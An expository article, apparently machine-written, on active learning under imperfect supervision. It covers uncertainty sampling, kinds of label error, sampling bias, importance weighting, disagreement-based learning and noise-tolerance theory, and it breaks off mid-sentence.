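# Adaptive data selection guided by an imperfect supervisor

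## The selection loop and the ways a supervisor can be wrong

Adaptive data selection is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program uses its results so far to pick the examples it will train on next. The usual aim is to reduce the labour of labelling data. According to figures collected in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), transcribing speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking every phoneme can take four hundred times as long. Building ImageNet, the set of some fifteen million labelled pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition, took 48,940 crowd workers and more than two years, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023). Adaptive selection can save much of this labour if a few hundred well-chosen labels train a model as well as thousands of random ones.

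The supervisor supplies those labels and makes mistakes. It can be a person, a crowd, a weaker model, a model acting as judge, or the majority vote of the model in training. The learner is the model that trains on the labels, and the selection rule is the procedure that decides which examples come next. The selection rule usually has no independent information about which labels are right, because it relies either on the supervisor directly or on the learner, whose information about the labels comes entirely from the supervisor. Selection might therefore produce a worse learner than random choice would with the same supervisor. It might merely pass on the supervisor's errors, and it might also hide them.

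### One round of the loop

The most common setting is pool-based active learning, which starts from a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. For example, a bank might want to sort complaints into mortgages, student loans and vehicle loans. A clerk has labelled fifty complaints, and ten thousand more are unlabelled. The bank fits a classifier to the fifty and uses it to give each of the ten thousand a probability for each category. It then scores the unlabelled complaints by how useful their labels would be, sends the top five to the clerk, adds the clerk's labels to the training set, and refits the classifier. The bank repeats this process until the budget runs out or the classifier is accurate enough.

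Everything turns on the scoring step. Uncertainty sampling, the simplest rule in wide use, picks the examples on which the current classifier is least certain. One measure of that is the margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities; the rule picks the smallest. Another is the entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability that example $x$ belongs to class $k$. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are all equal, and the rule picks the largest. The two can disagree:

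| Complaint | Mortgage | Student loan | Vehicle loan | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Margin sampling sends complaint A to the clerk because the classifier gives its top two categories nearly equal probability. Entropy sampling sends B because all three categories are still plausible. With only two classes, both measures always pick the example whose probability is nearest one half.

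Settles illustrates the gain from uncertainty sampling with 400 synthetic points from two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling reached 0.9. This example rather favors uncertainty sampling, because the best possible line between the clouds gets about 98% of points right, so the random draw looks unlucky. The gain was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where 30 queries brought uncertainty sampling to 0.81 and random selection to 0.73, averaged over ten splits of the data.

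Other selection methods use the same kind of loop. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions, observes only that action's reward, and uses the rewards seen so far to pick the next action. A curriculum is a rule that sets the order or frequency of the training examples a learner receives, often putting easy ones before hard ones.

Nothing in the selection loop checks the supervisor's labels. The textbook version assumes that every example has a single true label, that the supervisor returns it without error, and that all examples are equally hard or costly to label (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*). Even with error-free labels, sampling bias remains, because actively chosen training data no longer follow the population distribution (*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, 2021). The rest of this section covers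 supervisors who make errors.

### Target labels, observed labels and kinds of error

The target label is the one we want the learner to predict, and the observed label is the one the supervisor gives. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement, in which the observed label is a noisy reading of the target label, much as a survey answer is a noisy reading of how much television someone watches. The useful quantity is then the error rate $\eta(x)$, the probability that the observed label for example $x$ differs from its target label. Different kinds of supervisor error correspond to different shapes of $\eta(x)$.

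Random error occurs at the same rate on every example. A clerk labeling complaints knows that one concerns a mortgage but hits the wrong key, and this happens as often with easy complaints as with hard ones. Random error is the mildest kind because, when its rate is below one half, better classifiers still score better on average, and more labels can make up for the errors.

Difficulty-dependent error is more likely on hard examples, but even there a wrong label is less likely than a right one. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is a hard example because a careful reader may hesitate over whether the bird or the cage can talk. Chew and colleagues measured the effect on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. Odds slightly exaggerate the contrast, since the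 fitted model puts a typical annotator's error rate at about 6% on unambiguous pairs and about 35% on ambiguous ones. This fits the definition because the higher rate is still well below one half. However, the comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers derived the ambiguity flag from the same annotations.

Systematic error goes in the same direction for a whole class, group or kind of example. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites a clinical study in which pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through a fingertip, missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The paper also describes a subtler version, in which the label accurately measures the wrong thing. An American health-care algorithm used past costs as its label for medical need. Costs for Black patients were lower at the same level of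 need, so the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. Li and colleagues stress that the data alone cannot reveal such a bias, because it exists only relative to what one meant to predict.

A blind spot is a region of examples where the supervisor is wrong more often than right, so that $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026), ten freelance workers each labelled the same 3,000 news items as world, sports, business or science and technology. On 89 of the items, every worker who gave a label gave the wrong one. One item reported that currency traders were gloomier about the dollar than at any time in eighteen months. Its target label was "world", but nine workers chose business and one chose sports. Business is arguably the better label, so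 a blind spot, like a bias, depends on whose answer counts as correct. Models have blind spots too. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that pseudo-labels, which a model produces and a training procedure then treats as correct, can be wrong more than half the time in parts of the domain where the model has a systematic bias.

One half is the dividing line between hard cases and blind spots because repeated labelling improves accuracy above it and reduces accuracy below it. Suppose eleven labellers judge an example independently and each is right with probability 0.6. Their majority is right about 75% of the time, and adding more labellers would push that figure towards certainty. If each is right with probability 0.4 instead, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more labellers makes it worse. Second opinions are therefore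 worth paying for on hard cases, but in a blind spot they make a wrong label look more certain.

These kinds of error overlap. An oximeter that misses some low readings in one group makes a systematic error without necessarily having a blind spot there. The research literature also classifies errors differently. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three types of noise: symmetric noise, which has one fixed rate; class-conditional noise, whose rate depends only on the true class; and instance-dependent noise, whose rate varies with the individual example. The last type includes both hard cases and blind spots, which need to be separated here because extra votes correct errors on hard cases but entrench them in blind spots.

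### How the supervisor steers selection

Supervisor errors affect selection most directly through the labels that the learner fits. A wrong label shifts the learner's boundary between classes, which changes which examples count as uncertain and therefore which ones the rule selects next. In a simple example, a thousand points lie in a row, with negative target labels up to point 300 and positive ones after it. A learner using binary search first queries point 500, and the supervisor wrongly answers "negative". The learner then discards everything below 500, queries 750, 625, 562 and so on, gets a correct "positive" every time, and settles on a boundary just above 500. It misclassifies 200 of the thousand points even though eight of its nine labels are right. Random selection would have kept drawing points between 300 and 500, and their labels would have contradicted the wrong one. Ordinary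 classifiers are less brittle because they weigh all their labels together and keep the whole pool, but wrong labels affect their selection in the same way.

Some selection rules use the supervisor's confidence or votes instead of the learner's uncertainty. A self-training system may keep only the pseudo-labels to which its model assigns high probability. A crowdsourcing pipeline may send split votes back for another round and accept near-unanimous ones. One proposal that Gruber and colleagues survey aligns the model's uncertainty with the annotators'. These rules treat agreement as a sign of correctness, which is reasonable for hard cases. But nine out of ten votes on the dollar story were for the same wrong category, so a rule that prioritizes disagreement would skip it, and a rule that trains on agreement would include it as one of the safer examples.

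The third route is performance scores. Many rules buy more labels for the class or group on which the learner does worst, as measured against the supervisor's labels. Suppose a two-class learner is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The supervisor labels B perfectly but flips one label in five for A, at random. The learner then scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on A and 80% on B, so the rule buys more labels for A, although the learner actually does worse on B. Li and colleagues found this misidentification in experiments with simulated and real data, including with selection methods intended to promote fairness.

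A model that labels its own training data is vulnerable to all of these problems at once, because the same outputs supply the labels, the confidence and the score.

### Inheritance, amplification and concealment

The learner's true error, which Diochnos calls the risk, is how often its predictions differ from the target labels. When the supervisor also labels the test set, the measured error, or disagreement rate, is how often the predictions differ from the observed labels. Diochnos warns that evaluating with a faulty labeller gives only the disagreement rate.

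Inheritance means that the learner reproduces the supervisor's errors whether its training data were selected by a rule or at random. If the bank's clerk files every complaint about a refinanced student loan under "mortgage", a learner with plenty of the clerk's labels will do the same. Amplification means that the learner's true error is higher than it would have been under random selection with the same supervisor and the same number of labels. Concealment means that the measurements miss an error because they rely on the same supervisor. The loan example also shows concealment, since a learner that copies the clerk exactly has a measured error of zero and a true error equal to the clerk's.

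Of the three, amplification is the easiest to assert without evidence. Suppose active learning reaches 92% accuracy with correct labels and 84% with a flawed supervisor. Random selection with the flawed supervisor might have reached 82%, in which case selection helped, and the eight-point loss is the usual effect of bad labels. Only a run with random selection and the same supervisor can show whether selection made the loss worse, and many studies of selection under wrong labels do not include one.

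A selection rule can collect more wrong labels than random selection and still do better, if the correct labels it collects are informative enough, so counting wrong labels is not enough to judge it. There is good reason to expect some wrong labels. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the premise that people are more likely to mislabel examples for which the model has high entropy. In crowd data from Totakura and colleagues, entropy sampling got correct labels for about 66% of its queries on news items, against 71% for random selection. The figures were 67% and 72% on consumer complaints, and 50% and 57% on film plots. These are averages over three runs with a wide spread, but the direction was the same on all three datasets.

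*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tests whether margin sampling amplifies labeling errors by comparing it with random selection on three public two-class datasets. Uy generated the wrong labels in advance and used the same ones for both methods, so the methods differed only in which examples they asked about. The comparison covered 100 paired random seeds, average error rates from zero to 30%, and budgets of up to 120 labels. With correct labels, margin sampling led by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) over the full range of budgets. Wrong labels shrank that lead in some conditions, but the mean lead never fell below zero.

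The experiment also shows why the comparison should include a run with correct labels. On one dataset, of telescope signals, margin sampling with correct labels improved balanced accuracy but lowered average precision, a measure of how well the learner ranks positives above negatives, by 2.2 points. Someone who tested only the flawed supervisor, and only on average precision, could easily have blamed the supervisor for a drop that selection causes by itself. The reassuring result is also limited, because Uy kept the chance of a wrong label below 45% for every example. The simulated supervisor therefore made many mistakes on hard cases, but there were no examples it was more likely to label wrongly than correctly.

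## How choosing examples skews the sample when every label is correct

Selecting examples can make a learner worse even when the supervisor labels every one correctly. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows this with four groups of points on a line. The learner has to choose a threshold, and it predicts "negative" to the left and "positive" to the right.

| Group, left to right | Share of data | Target labels | Errors with threshold inside group 3 | Errors with threshold between groups 1 and 2 |
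|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner starts with a few random labels, which will probably all come from groups 1 and 4, since those hold 90% of the data. In Dasgupta's layout, the first boundary falls inside group 3. Uncertainty sampling queries the point nearest the boundary, so the first query and all later ones come from group 3. Although every label is correct, the learner settles on a boundary in the middle of group 3 and stays at 5% error however many labels it requests. Random selection would eventually sample enough of group 2 to reveal the threshold with 2.5% error.

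This problem depends on the starting labels missing group 2. Ten random labels miss it about 60% of the time and 50 miss it about 8% of the time, so starting with just 40 more random labels greatly reduces the risk here. A larger random start helps less with smaller groups, since 50 labels still miss a group with 1% of the data about 60% of the time. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more places a group could go unnoticed.

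The learner goes wrong partly because no threshold can classify both group 2 and group 3 correctly, so it has to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. It also relies on a single best classifier, which classifies group 2 as negative with high confidence even though the learner has no labels from that group. *k-Volume* (2026) describes a two-dimensional version, in which a misplaced boundary leads the learner to query only one class, which the classifier already gets right.

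### Why uncertainty sampling settles in such places

The threshold inside group 3 is a local minimum of the error rate, because a small move in either direction adds errors. Mussmann and Liang, in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, show that uncertainty sampling heads for minima of this kind quite generally. The zero-one loss is just the error rate. Minimizing it directly is computationally intractable, so classifiers usually minimize a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which also penalizes correct predictions made with little confidence. When a new labelled example $z_t$ joins the training set, refitting moves the parameters $\theta$ by

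$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - H_t^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_t, \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the smooth loss on the new example and $H_t$ is a matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If $z_t$ is a random example, $\nabla\ell$ averages out to the gradient of the smooth loss over the whole population. If $z_t$ lies on the current boundary, $\nabla\ell$ points on average along the gradient of the error rate instead. The reason is that a slight shift of the boundary changes only the predictions right beside it, so the examples there decide whether the error rate goes up or down. The proof assumes a pool so large that some example always lies almost exactly on the boundary.

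Descending the error rate can end at a poor classifier, because the error rate can have many local minima. Mussmann and Liang simulated two classes made up of four clusters containing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. Random sampling led to the minimum of the logistic loss, where the classifier had 18% error. Uncertainty sampling ended with an error rate just over 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two labelled points it started from.

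Mussmann and Liang then ran uncertainty sampling on 25 real datasets, with starting sets of 2 to 7,000 labels. For most datasets and most starting sizes, it settled at a higher average error than a classifier trained on all 7,000 training examples, which is the error random sampling eventually reaches. Both the average error and its spread fell as the starting set grew. These results are about final error, so they don't show which method is better with a few hundred labels. Uncertainty sampling can also beat training on all the data. In the original uncertainty-sampling experiments, which Mussmann and Liang quote, 999 chosen examples beat the full training set of 319,463 on six of ten text categories.

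Descent on the error rate may also explain why margin sampling lowered average precision on Uy's telescope data even with correct labels. Average precision depends on the ranking of all the examples, and labels for examples near the boundary provide little information about those far from it.

### Keeping every plausible classifier in play

Disagreement-based learning avoids errors from a skewed sample by keeping every classifier consistent with the labels so far. In the simplest version, due to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, examples arrive one at a time. If the remaining classifiers disagree about an example, the learner queries its label and discards every classifier that the label contradicts. If they all agree, the learner infers the label without querying it.

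That version works only if some classifier makes no errors at all. In the four-group example every threshold makes some, so the learner would end up discarding all of them. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford with the first real progress on this harder case, in 2006, and Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni with a simpler algorithm a year later. Roughly, the simpler algorithm keeps the classifiers

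$$\mathcal{H}_{t+1} = \{h \in \mathcal{H}_t : \mathrm{err}_t(h) \le \min_{h'} \mathrm{err}_t(h') + \Delta_t\},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t(h)$ is the error of classifier $h$ on the examples so far and $\Delta_t$ is a margin for bad luck, which shrinks as examples accumulate.

If the starting labels come only from groups 1 and 4, every threshold between those groups remains a candidate. These thresholds disagree about groups 2 and 3, so the learner queries both groups and infers the labels of most other points. Each label from group 2 is evidence against the thresholds to its right. The learner rules out the threshold inside group 3 once the gap between 5% and 2.5% exceeds $\Delta_t$.

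The learner adds the inferred labels to its training set, which keeps the four groups in their true proportions. Some inferred labels may be wrong, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the surviving classifiers. They all agree with each inferred label, so a wrong one changes all their error counts by the same amount.

How many labels this saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. The standard measure is the disagreement coefficient,

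$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P(\text{classifiers within distance } r \text{ of the best one disagree about } x)}{r},$$

where the distance between two classifiers is the share of the data they label differently. (This $\theta$ is unrelated to the parameters above.) For thresholds on a line $\theta$ is 2, because the thresholds within distance $r$ of the best one disagree only about a stretch of mass $r$ on each side of it. For classifiers that label an interval positive, $\theta$ is at least one divided by the share of the data inside the true interval, so an interval with 1% of the data gives at least 100.

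Let $\nu$ be the error of the best available classifier, $\varepsilon$ the excess error one will accept, and $d$ the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, random selection needs about $d/\varepsilon + d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and the disagreement-based algorithm needs about $\theta\,(d \log^2(1/\varepsilon) + d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2)$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the second terms dominate, and the disagreement-based algorithm needs about $\theta\nu$ times as many labels as random selection. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, that is $\theta/20$ times as many. For two decades it was unclear whether the factor $\theta$ was avoidable. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that it is avoidable by giving an algorithm that removes $\theta$ from the leading term,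 so every class of classifiers benefits from active learning.

In one of Dasgupta's simulations, where the data had ten dimensions and the best linear classifier had an error of 5%, 50 queries did as well as about 500 randomly selected labels. However, the simulation set $\Delta_t$ using knowledge of the best classifier, which a real learner does not have, and the advantage appeared only after the error had fallen to about 8%. Dasgupta notes that the algorithm usually queries far too many points when it uses margins that theory can justify. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, add that maintaining the set of surviving classifiers looks intractable for neural networks, and that one modelling or computational mishap can permanently exclude the best classifier.

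### Weighting each label by the inverse of its probability

The second cure lets the learner query some regions more than others and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give the procedure. For each arriving example $x_t$ the learner picks a probability $p_t$ and flips a coin that comes up heads with that probability. On heads it queries the label $y_t$ and gives it weight $1/p_t$, and on tails it moves on. Write $\ell_t(h)$ for the loss of classifier $h$ on example $t$, and let $Q_t$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After $T$ examples the estimated loss of $h$ is

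$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{Q_1}{p_1}\,\ell_1(h) + \dots + \frac{Q_T}{p_T}\,\ell_T(h)\right).$$

To see that the estimate is unbiased, fix the example, its label and everything that happened before. Only the coin is still random, and its average is $p_t$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell_t(h)\right] = \frac{p_t}{p_t}\,\ell_t(h) = \ell_t(h).$$

Each term therefore has the same average as if the learner had obtained every label. The argument requires that $p_t$ be above zero everywhere and that the coin flip not depend on the unseen label.

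Suppose a thousand points arrive in Dasgupta's proportions, and the learner queries group 3 with probability 1 and everything else with probability 0.1. It gets about 145 labels, 50 of them from group 3 and only 5 from group 2. Without weights, the threshold inside group 3 makes 5 errors on these labels and the better threshold makes 25, so the learner picks the wrong one. With weights, the 5 errors count ten times each and come to 50 in a thousand, against 25 in a thousand for the better threshold. The learner therefore needs both the labels from group 2 and the weights to choose correctly.

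Small probabilities make the estimate noisy. If a classifier gets an example wrong, that example adds $1/p$ to the sum with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so its contribution has mean 1 and variance $1/p - 1$. The variance is 9 at $p = 0.1$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. In the thousand-point example, when group 2 has probability 0.1, the learner prefers the wrong threshold in about 11% of runs because it gets too few labels from group 2. At 0.01, it prefers the wrong threshold in about 60% of runs because it gets no labels from group 2. In most of the other runs, it gets one label from group 2, whose weight of 100 puts the estimated error at 10%, twice the true value. In the worst-case guarantee of Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, a minimum probability of $p_{\min}$ can multiply the number of labels required by $2/p_{\min}^2$, which is 200 for $p_{\min} = 0.1$.

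The choice of $p_t$ therefore matters a great deal. The 2008 method sets it to the largest difference in loss on $x_t$ between any two classifiers still in play, so no surviving comparison can rest on a huge weight. The 2010 method dispenses with the set of survivors. It finds the best classifier so far and the best alternative that labels $x_k$ differently, measures the gap $G_k$ between their weighted errors, and queries with probability of roughly

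$$\frac{1+G_k}{G_k^2}\cdot\frac{C\log k}{k-1},$$

capped at 1, where $C$ is a constant. In the four-group example, a threshold to the left of group 2 fits the starting labels just as well as one to its right. The gap is zero, and the learner queries the first point it meets in group 2 for certain.

Weights cannot restore detail, though, because a region with a tenth of its usual labels, each counted ten times, has the right total weight but few distinct examples. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, argue that for this reason no actively chosen sample can suit every model that might later train on it. They also built a dataset on which single outliers with large weights distorted the final classifier, making it consistently worse than one trained on random examples. They report that this failure was quite hard to produce on purpose.

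Both cures rely on correct labels. If the supervisor mislabeled group 2 as negative, the learner would query the group under either cure and still choose the worse threshold.

### Flexible models and the bias that helps

In pool-based learning the plain weight $1/p$ is no longer right, because the learner cannot draw the same example twice. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, derives the weight that is. If the learner picks $M$ examples from a pool of $N$ and picks the $m$-th with probability $q_m$, the weight is

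$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

Under random selection, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. On the first of 100 picks from a pool of 10,000, an example ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of about 0.11, and one a tenth as likely gets about 9.9. If the rule gives some examples no chance of being picked, the estimate leaves out exactly their share of the loss. So if a learner never queries group 2, the threshold inside group 3 appears to make no errors. Many rules always pick the top-scoring example, which gives the others no chance, but it is easy to add randomness, for instance by occasionally picking uniformly at random.

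The three researchers then trained models with and without the weights. In linear regression the weights helped, and the model came close to the best attainable test loss with few labels. For a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the loss estimate, as intended, and yet test loss and accuracy got slightly worse. The result was similar or neutral on clothing images, with a different kind of network and with balanced classes. (The main digit data included some noisy labels, so not every run was a pure case of correct labels.)

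Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which raises the training loss. The measured biases had opposite signs, and on the digits they were similar in size. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because adding the same amount to every model's loss would not change which model has the lowest loss. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. A flexible model can fit both groups 2 and 3 correctly once it has labels from each, so there is no trade-off for the weights to correct.

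The weights are useful for testing a finished model, because testing involves no fitting. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to evaluate language models on a small number of chosen questions. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) shows that leaving out the weights biases the estimated error.

In one theoretical case, the skew accounts for all of the benefit of active learning. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (2024) proves, for a simple neural network on a stylized data distribution, that random and uncertainty sampling both bring the training loss close to zero, but only uncertainty sampling makes the test error negligible. Typical gains are much smaller. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that active learning alone improved on random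 sampling by only 1–4%, while training on altered copies of the labelled examples, or learning from the unlabelled ones as well, brought improvements of up to 60%.

### Models that cannot fit the truth

Flexibility matters because most of the harm from skewed samples occurs when the model class does not contain the truth, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, without noise, and the learner fits a straight line. The most informative places to measure for a line are the two ends, and fitting to those points gives $y = x$. The best line for the whole range is $y = x - 1/6$, with a mean squared error of 1/180. The line through the ends has an error of 1/30, six times as large. A learner that fitted a curve of the form $y = ax^2$ would find the right curve from the same two points.

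Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues studied this skew in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). In Bayesian adaptive design, the learner keeps a probability distribution over parameters and picks the measurement it expects to be most informative about them. The researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which the true relationship was quadratic. When the fitted model was quadratic or cubic, adaptive design reached the same final loss as random sampling, but sooner. When the fitted model was linear, adaptive design ended with a higher loss than random sampling, and the gap grew with the misfit. In linear models the best sequence of measurements does not depend on the results, so the labels had no influence on which measurements were chosen, and the harm in those runs came from the unrepresentative sample alone.

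Adaptive selection also led to worse predictions than random selection in a simulation of how people choose between gambles. The learner assumed that choices follow expected utility theory, in which a person weighs each outcome's value by its probability. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. One remedy was to have the model assume more noise than there really was. In the regression simulations, assuming ten times the noise made the bias disappear. Nearly all of that improvement came from less confident predictions rather than from a different choice of measurements. The drawback is that the learner can conclude less from the same data.

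A follow-up by Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, shows that an unrepresentative sample need not be a bad one. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best model in the class and $\hat f$ the fitted model. Averaged over the test population, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f).$$

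The first term is the error from using the wrong model class, and no choice of data can change it. The second is the error in fitting. For the straight line above, they are 1/180 and 5/180, and the third term is zero. In nonlinear models the third term can be negative, so the fitting error partly offsets the misfit. Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule to produce such offsets. In simulations of locating a sound source and of timing blood samples after a drug dose, it had the lowest error of the four methods they compared, although its samples were the least representative. The rule has to rely on an estimate of where the offsets lie, since the truth is unknown.

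The best way to choose examples also depends on how many labels have been collected. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, start from an upper bound on the true error that includes a term for the mismatch between the selected examples and the population. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, this mismatch was the main obstacle up to about 5,000 labels, and picking typical examples gave a lead of about two percentage points. Between 5,000 and 25,000 labels, spreading the examples out helped, and uncertainty sampling worked well only after that. This fits Mussmann and Liang's finding that uncertainty sampling does better from a large starting set. However, the theory assumes that the selection rule will eventually give every region some chance of being selected, and this assumption fails when a learner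 never queries group 2.

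## What theory guarantees when labels are wrong

Random selection, importance weighting and disagreement-based learning all lead to the classifier with the lowest error on the supervisor's labels. When some of those labels are wrong, that classifier may not have the lowest true error. For two-class problems, a short formula shows when this happens.

Let $r(x)$, written $\eta(x)$ above, be the chance that the supervisor errs on example $x$. If a classifier $h$ predicts the target label $t(x)$, it disagrees with the observed label only when the supervisor errs, which has probability $r(x)$. If $h$ predicts the other label, it disagrees only when the supervisor is right, which has probability $1-r(x)$. The second probability exceeds the first by $1-2r(x)$, so averaging over the population gives

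$$\text{observed error of } h = \mathbb{E}[r(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(1-2r(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq t(x)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every classifier, so only the second affects which one looks best. In that term each true mistake counts for $1-2r(x)$ instead of 1.

### Errors that stay below one half

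With random error, $r$ is constant and the formula becomes $r + (1-2r)\times\text{true error}$, so classifiers with lower true error still have lower observed error when $r$ is below one half. Diochnos, who credits the result to Angluin and Laird, points out that it holds even if no available classifier is perfect. The differences between classifiers get smaller, though. When the supervisor errs 20% of the time, true errors of 2.5% and 5% become observed errors of 21.5% and 23%. The number of random labels that Angluin and Laird's guarantee requires grows with $1/(1-2r)^2$, which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

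When the supervisor errs more often on hard examples, a classifier's mistakes on those examples raise its observed error less than mistakes on easy ones, but every mistake still raises it. A learner that can choose each example's label separately therefore still minimizes observed error by choosing the target label. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this and shows that if $r(x)$ never exceeds $r_{\max}$, the learner's excess true error is at most $1/(1-2r_{\max})$ times its excess observed error. At $r_{\max}=0.4$, a learner within one percentage point of the lowest possible observed error is within five points of the lowest possible true error.

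This result covers only plain accuracy. Suppose a hospital treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of having a disease, because missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person. If the supervisor wrongly labels 30% of some group of healthy patients as diseased, the chance of disease estimated from the labels is 30% for that group, and the hospital treats them all. Menon and colleagues show that avoiding this requires knowing $r(x)$, and that the same problem affects balanced error and the F-score, two common measures for data with a rare class.

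The result can also fail when the learner must choose from a limited class. To show how in the four-group example, we vary the supervisor's error rate on group 2 and keep all its other labels correct.

| Supervisor's error rate on group 2 | Observed error, threshold between groups 1 and 2 (true error 2.5%) | Observed error, threshold inside group 3 (true error 5%) | Label a flexible learner gives group 2 |
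|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5% | positive (correct) |
| 20% | 3.5% | 4% | positive (correct) |
| 40% | 4.5% | 3% | positive (correct) |
| 60% | 5.5% | 2% | negative (wrong) |
| 100% | 7.5% | 0% | negative (wrong) |

The worse threshold scores better on the supervisor's labels once the supervisor's error rate on group 2 passes 25%. That threshold makes mistakes only on group 2, and it makes twice as many as the other threshold. The supervisor's errors reduce how much those mistakes count against it, and above 25% they count for less than half. At 40%, the supervisor is still more likely to be right than wrong on every example, but a learner limited to thresholds picks the worse one however many randomly chosen examples are labeled. A flexible learner can still learn the correct labels at any error rate below 50%.

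### A supervisor who gets a whole group wrong

When $r(x)$ is above one half, $1-2r(x)$ is negative, so a classifier lowers its observed error by getting the target label wrong. In the last row of the table, the supervisor labels all of group 2 negative. Random selection and importance weighting now both converge to the threshold inside group 3, with 5% true error and 0% observed error.

The disagreement-based learner settles there too. It may well reject the better threshold faster than it rejected the worse one with correct labels, because the gap in observed error is now 7.5 points instead of 2.5. A flexible model could fit groups 2 and 3 correctly when the labels were right, but now it reproduces the supervisor's labels and also ends at 5% true error. This is both concealment and inheritance. It counts as inheritance because selection makes no difference to the final error.

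No number of extra labels from this supervisor would reveal the problem, because its labels are exactly those a perfect supervisor would give if group 2 really were negative. Diochnos describes a way to estimate the error rate from the labels themselves. It works for random error if the class contains the target classifier, because with enough data the lowest observed error in the class equals $r$. Here it would estimate the supervisor's error rate as zero, although 5% of the labels are wrong.

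Diochnos also gives a version of a proof by Kearns and Li that uses the same kind of ambiguity. An adversary may replace some of the training examples, and the learner must reach a true error below $\varepsilon$. Suppose one example $v$ makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, and two candidate classifiers disagree about it. If the adversary replaces a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples with wrongly labelled copies of $v$, then $v$ appears equally often with each label, and the learner can never determine which classifier is right. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the adversary needs to replace just under 4.8% of the training data. By contrast, a learner with enough labels can tolerate random error at any rate below 50%, so the placement of wrong labels can matter much more than their number.

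### How selection changes the formula

Let $s(x)$ be how many times as often a selection rule picks $x$ as random selection would. Without importance weights, the learner then compares classifiers by

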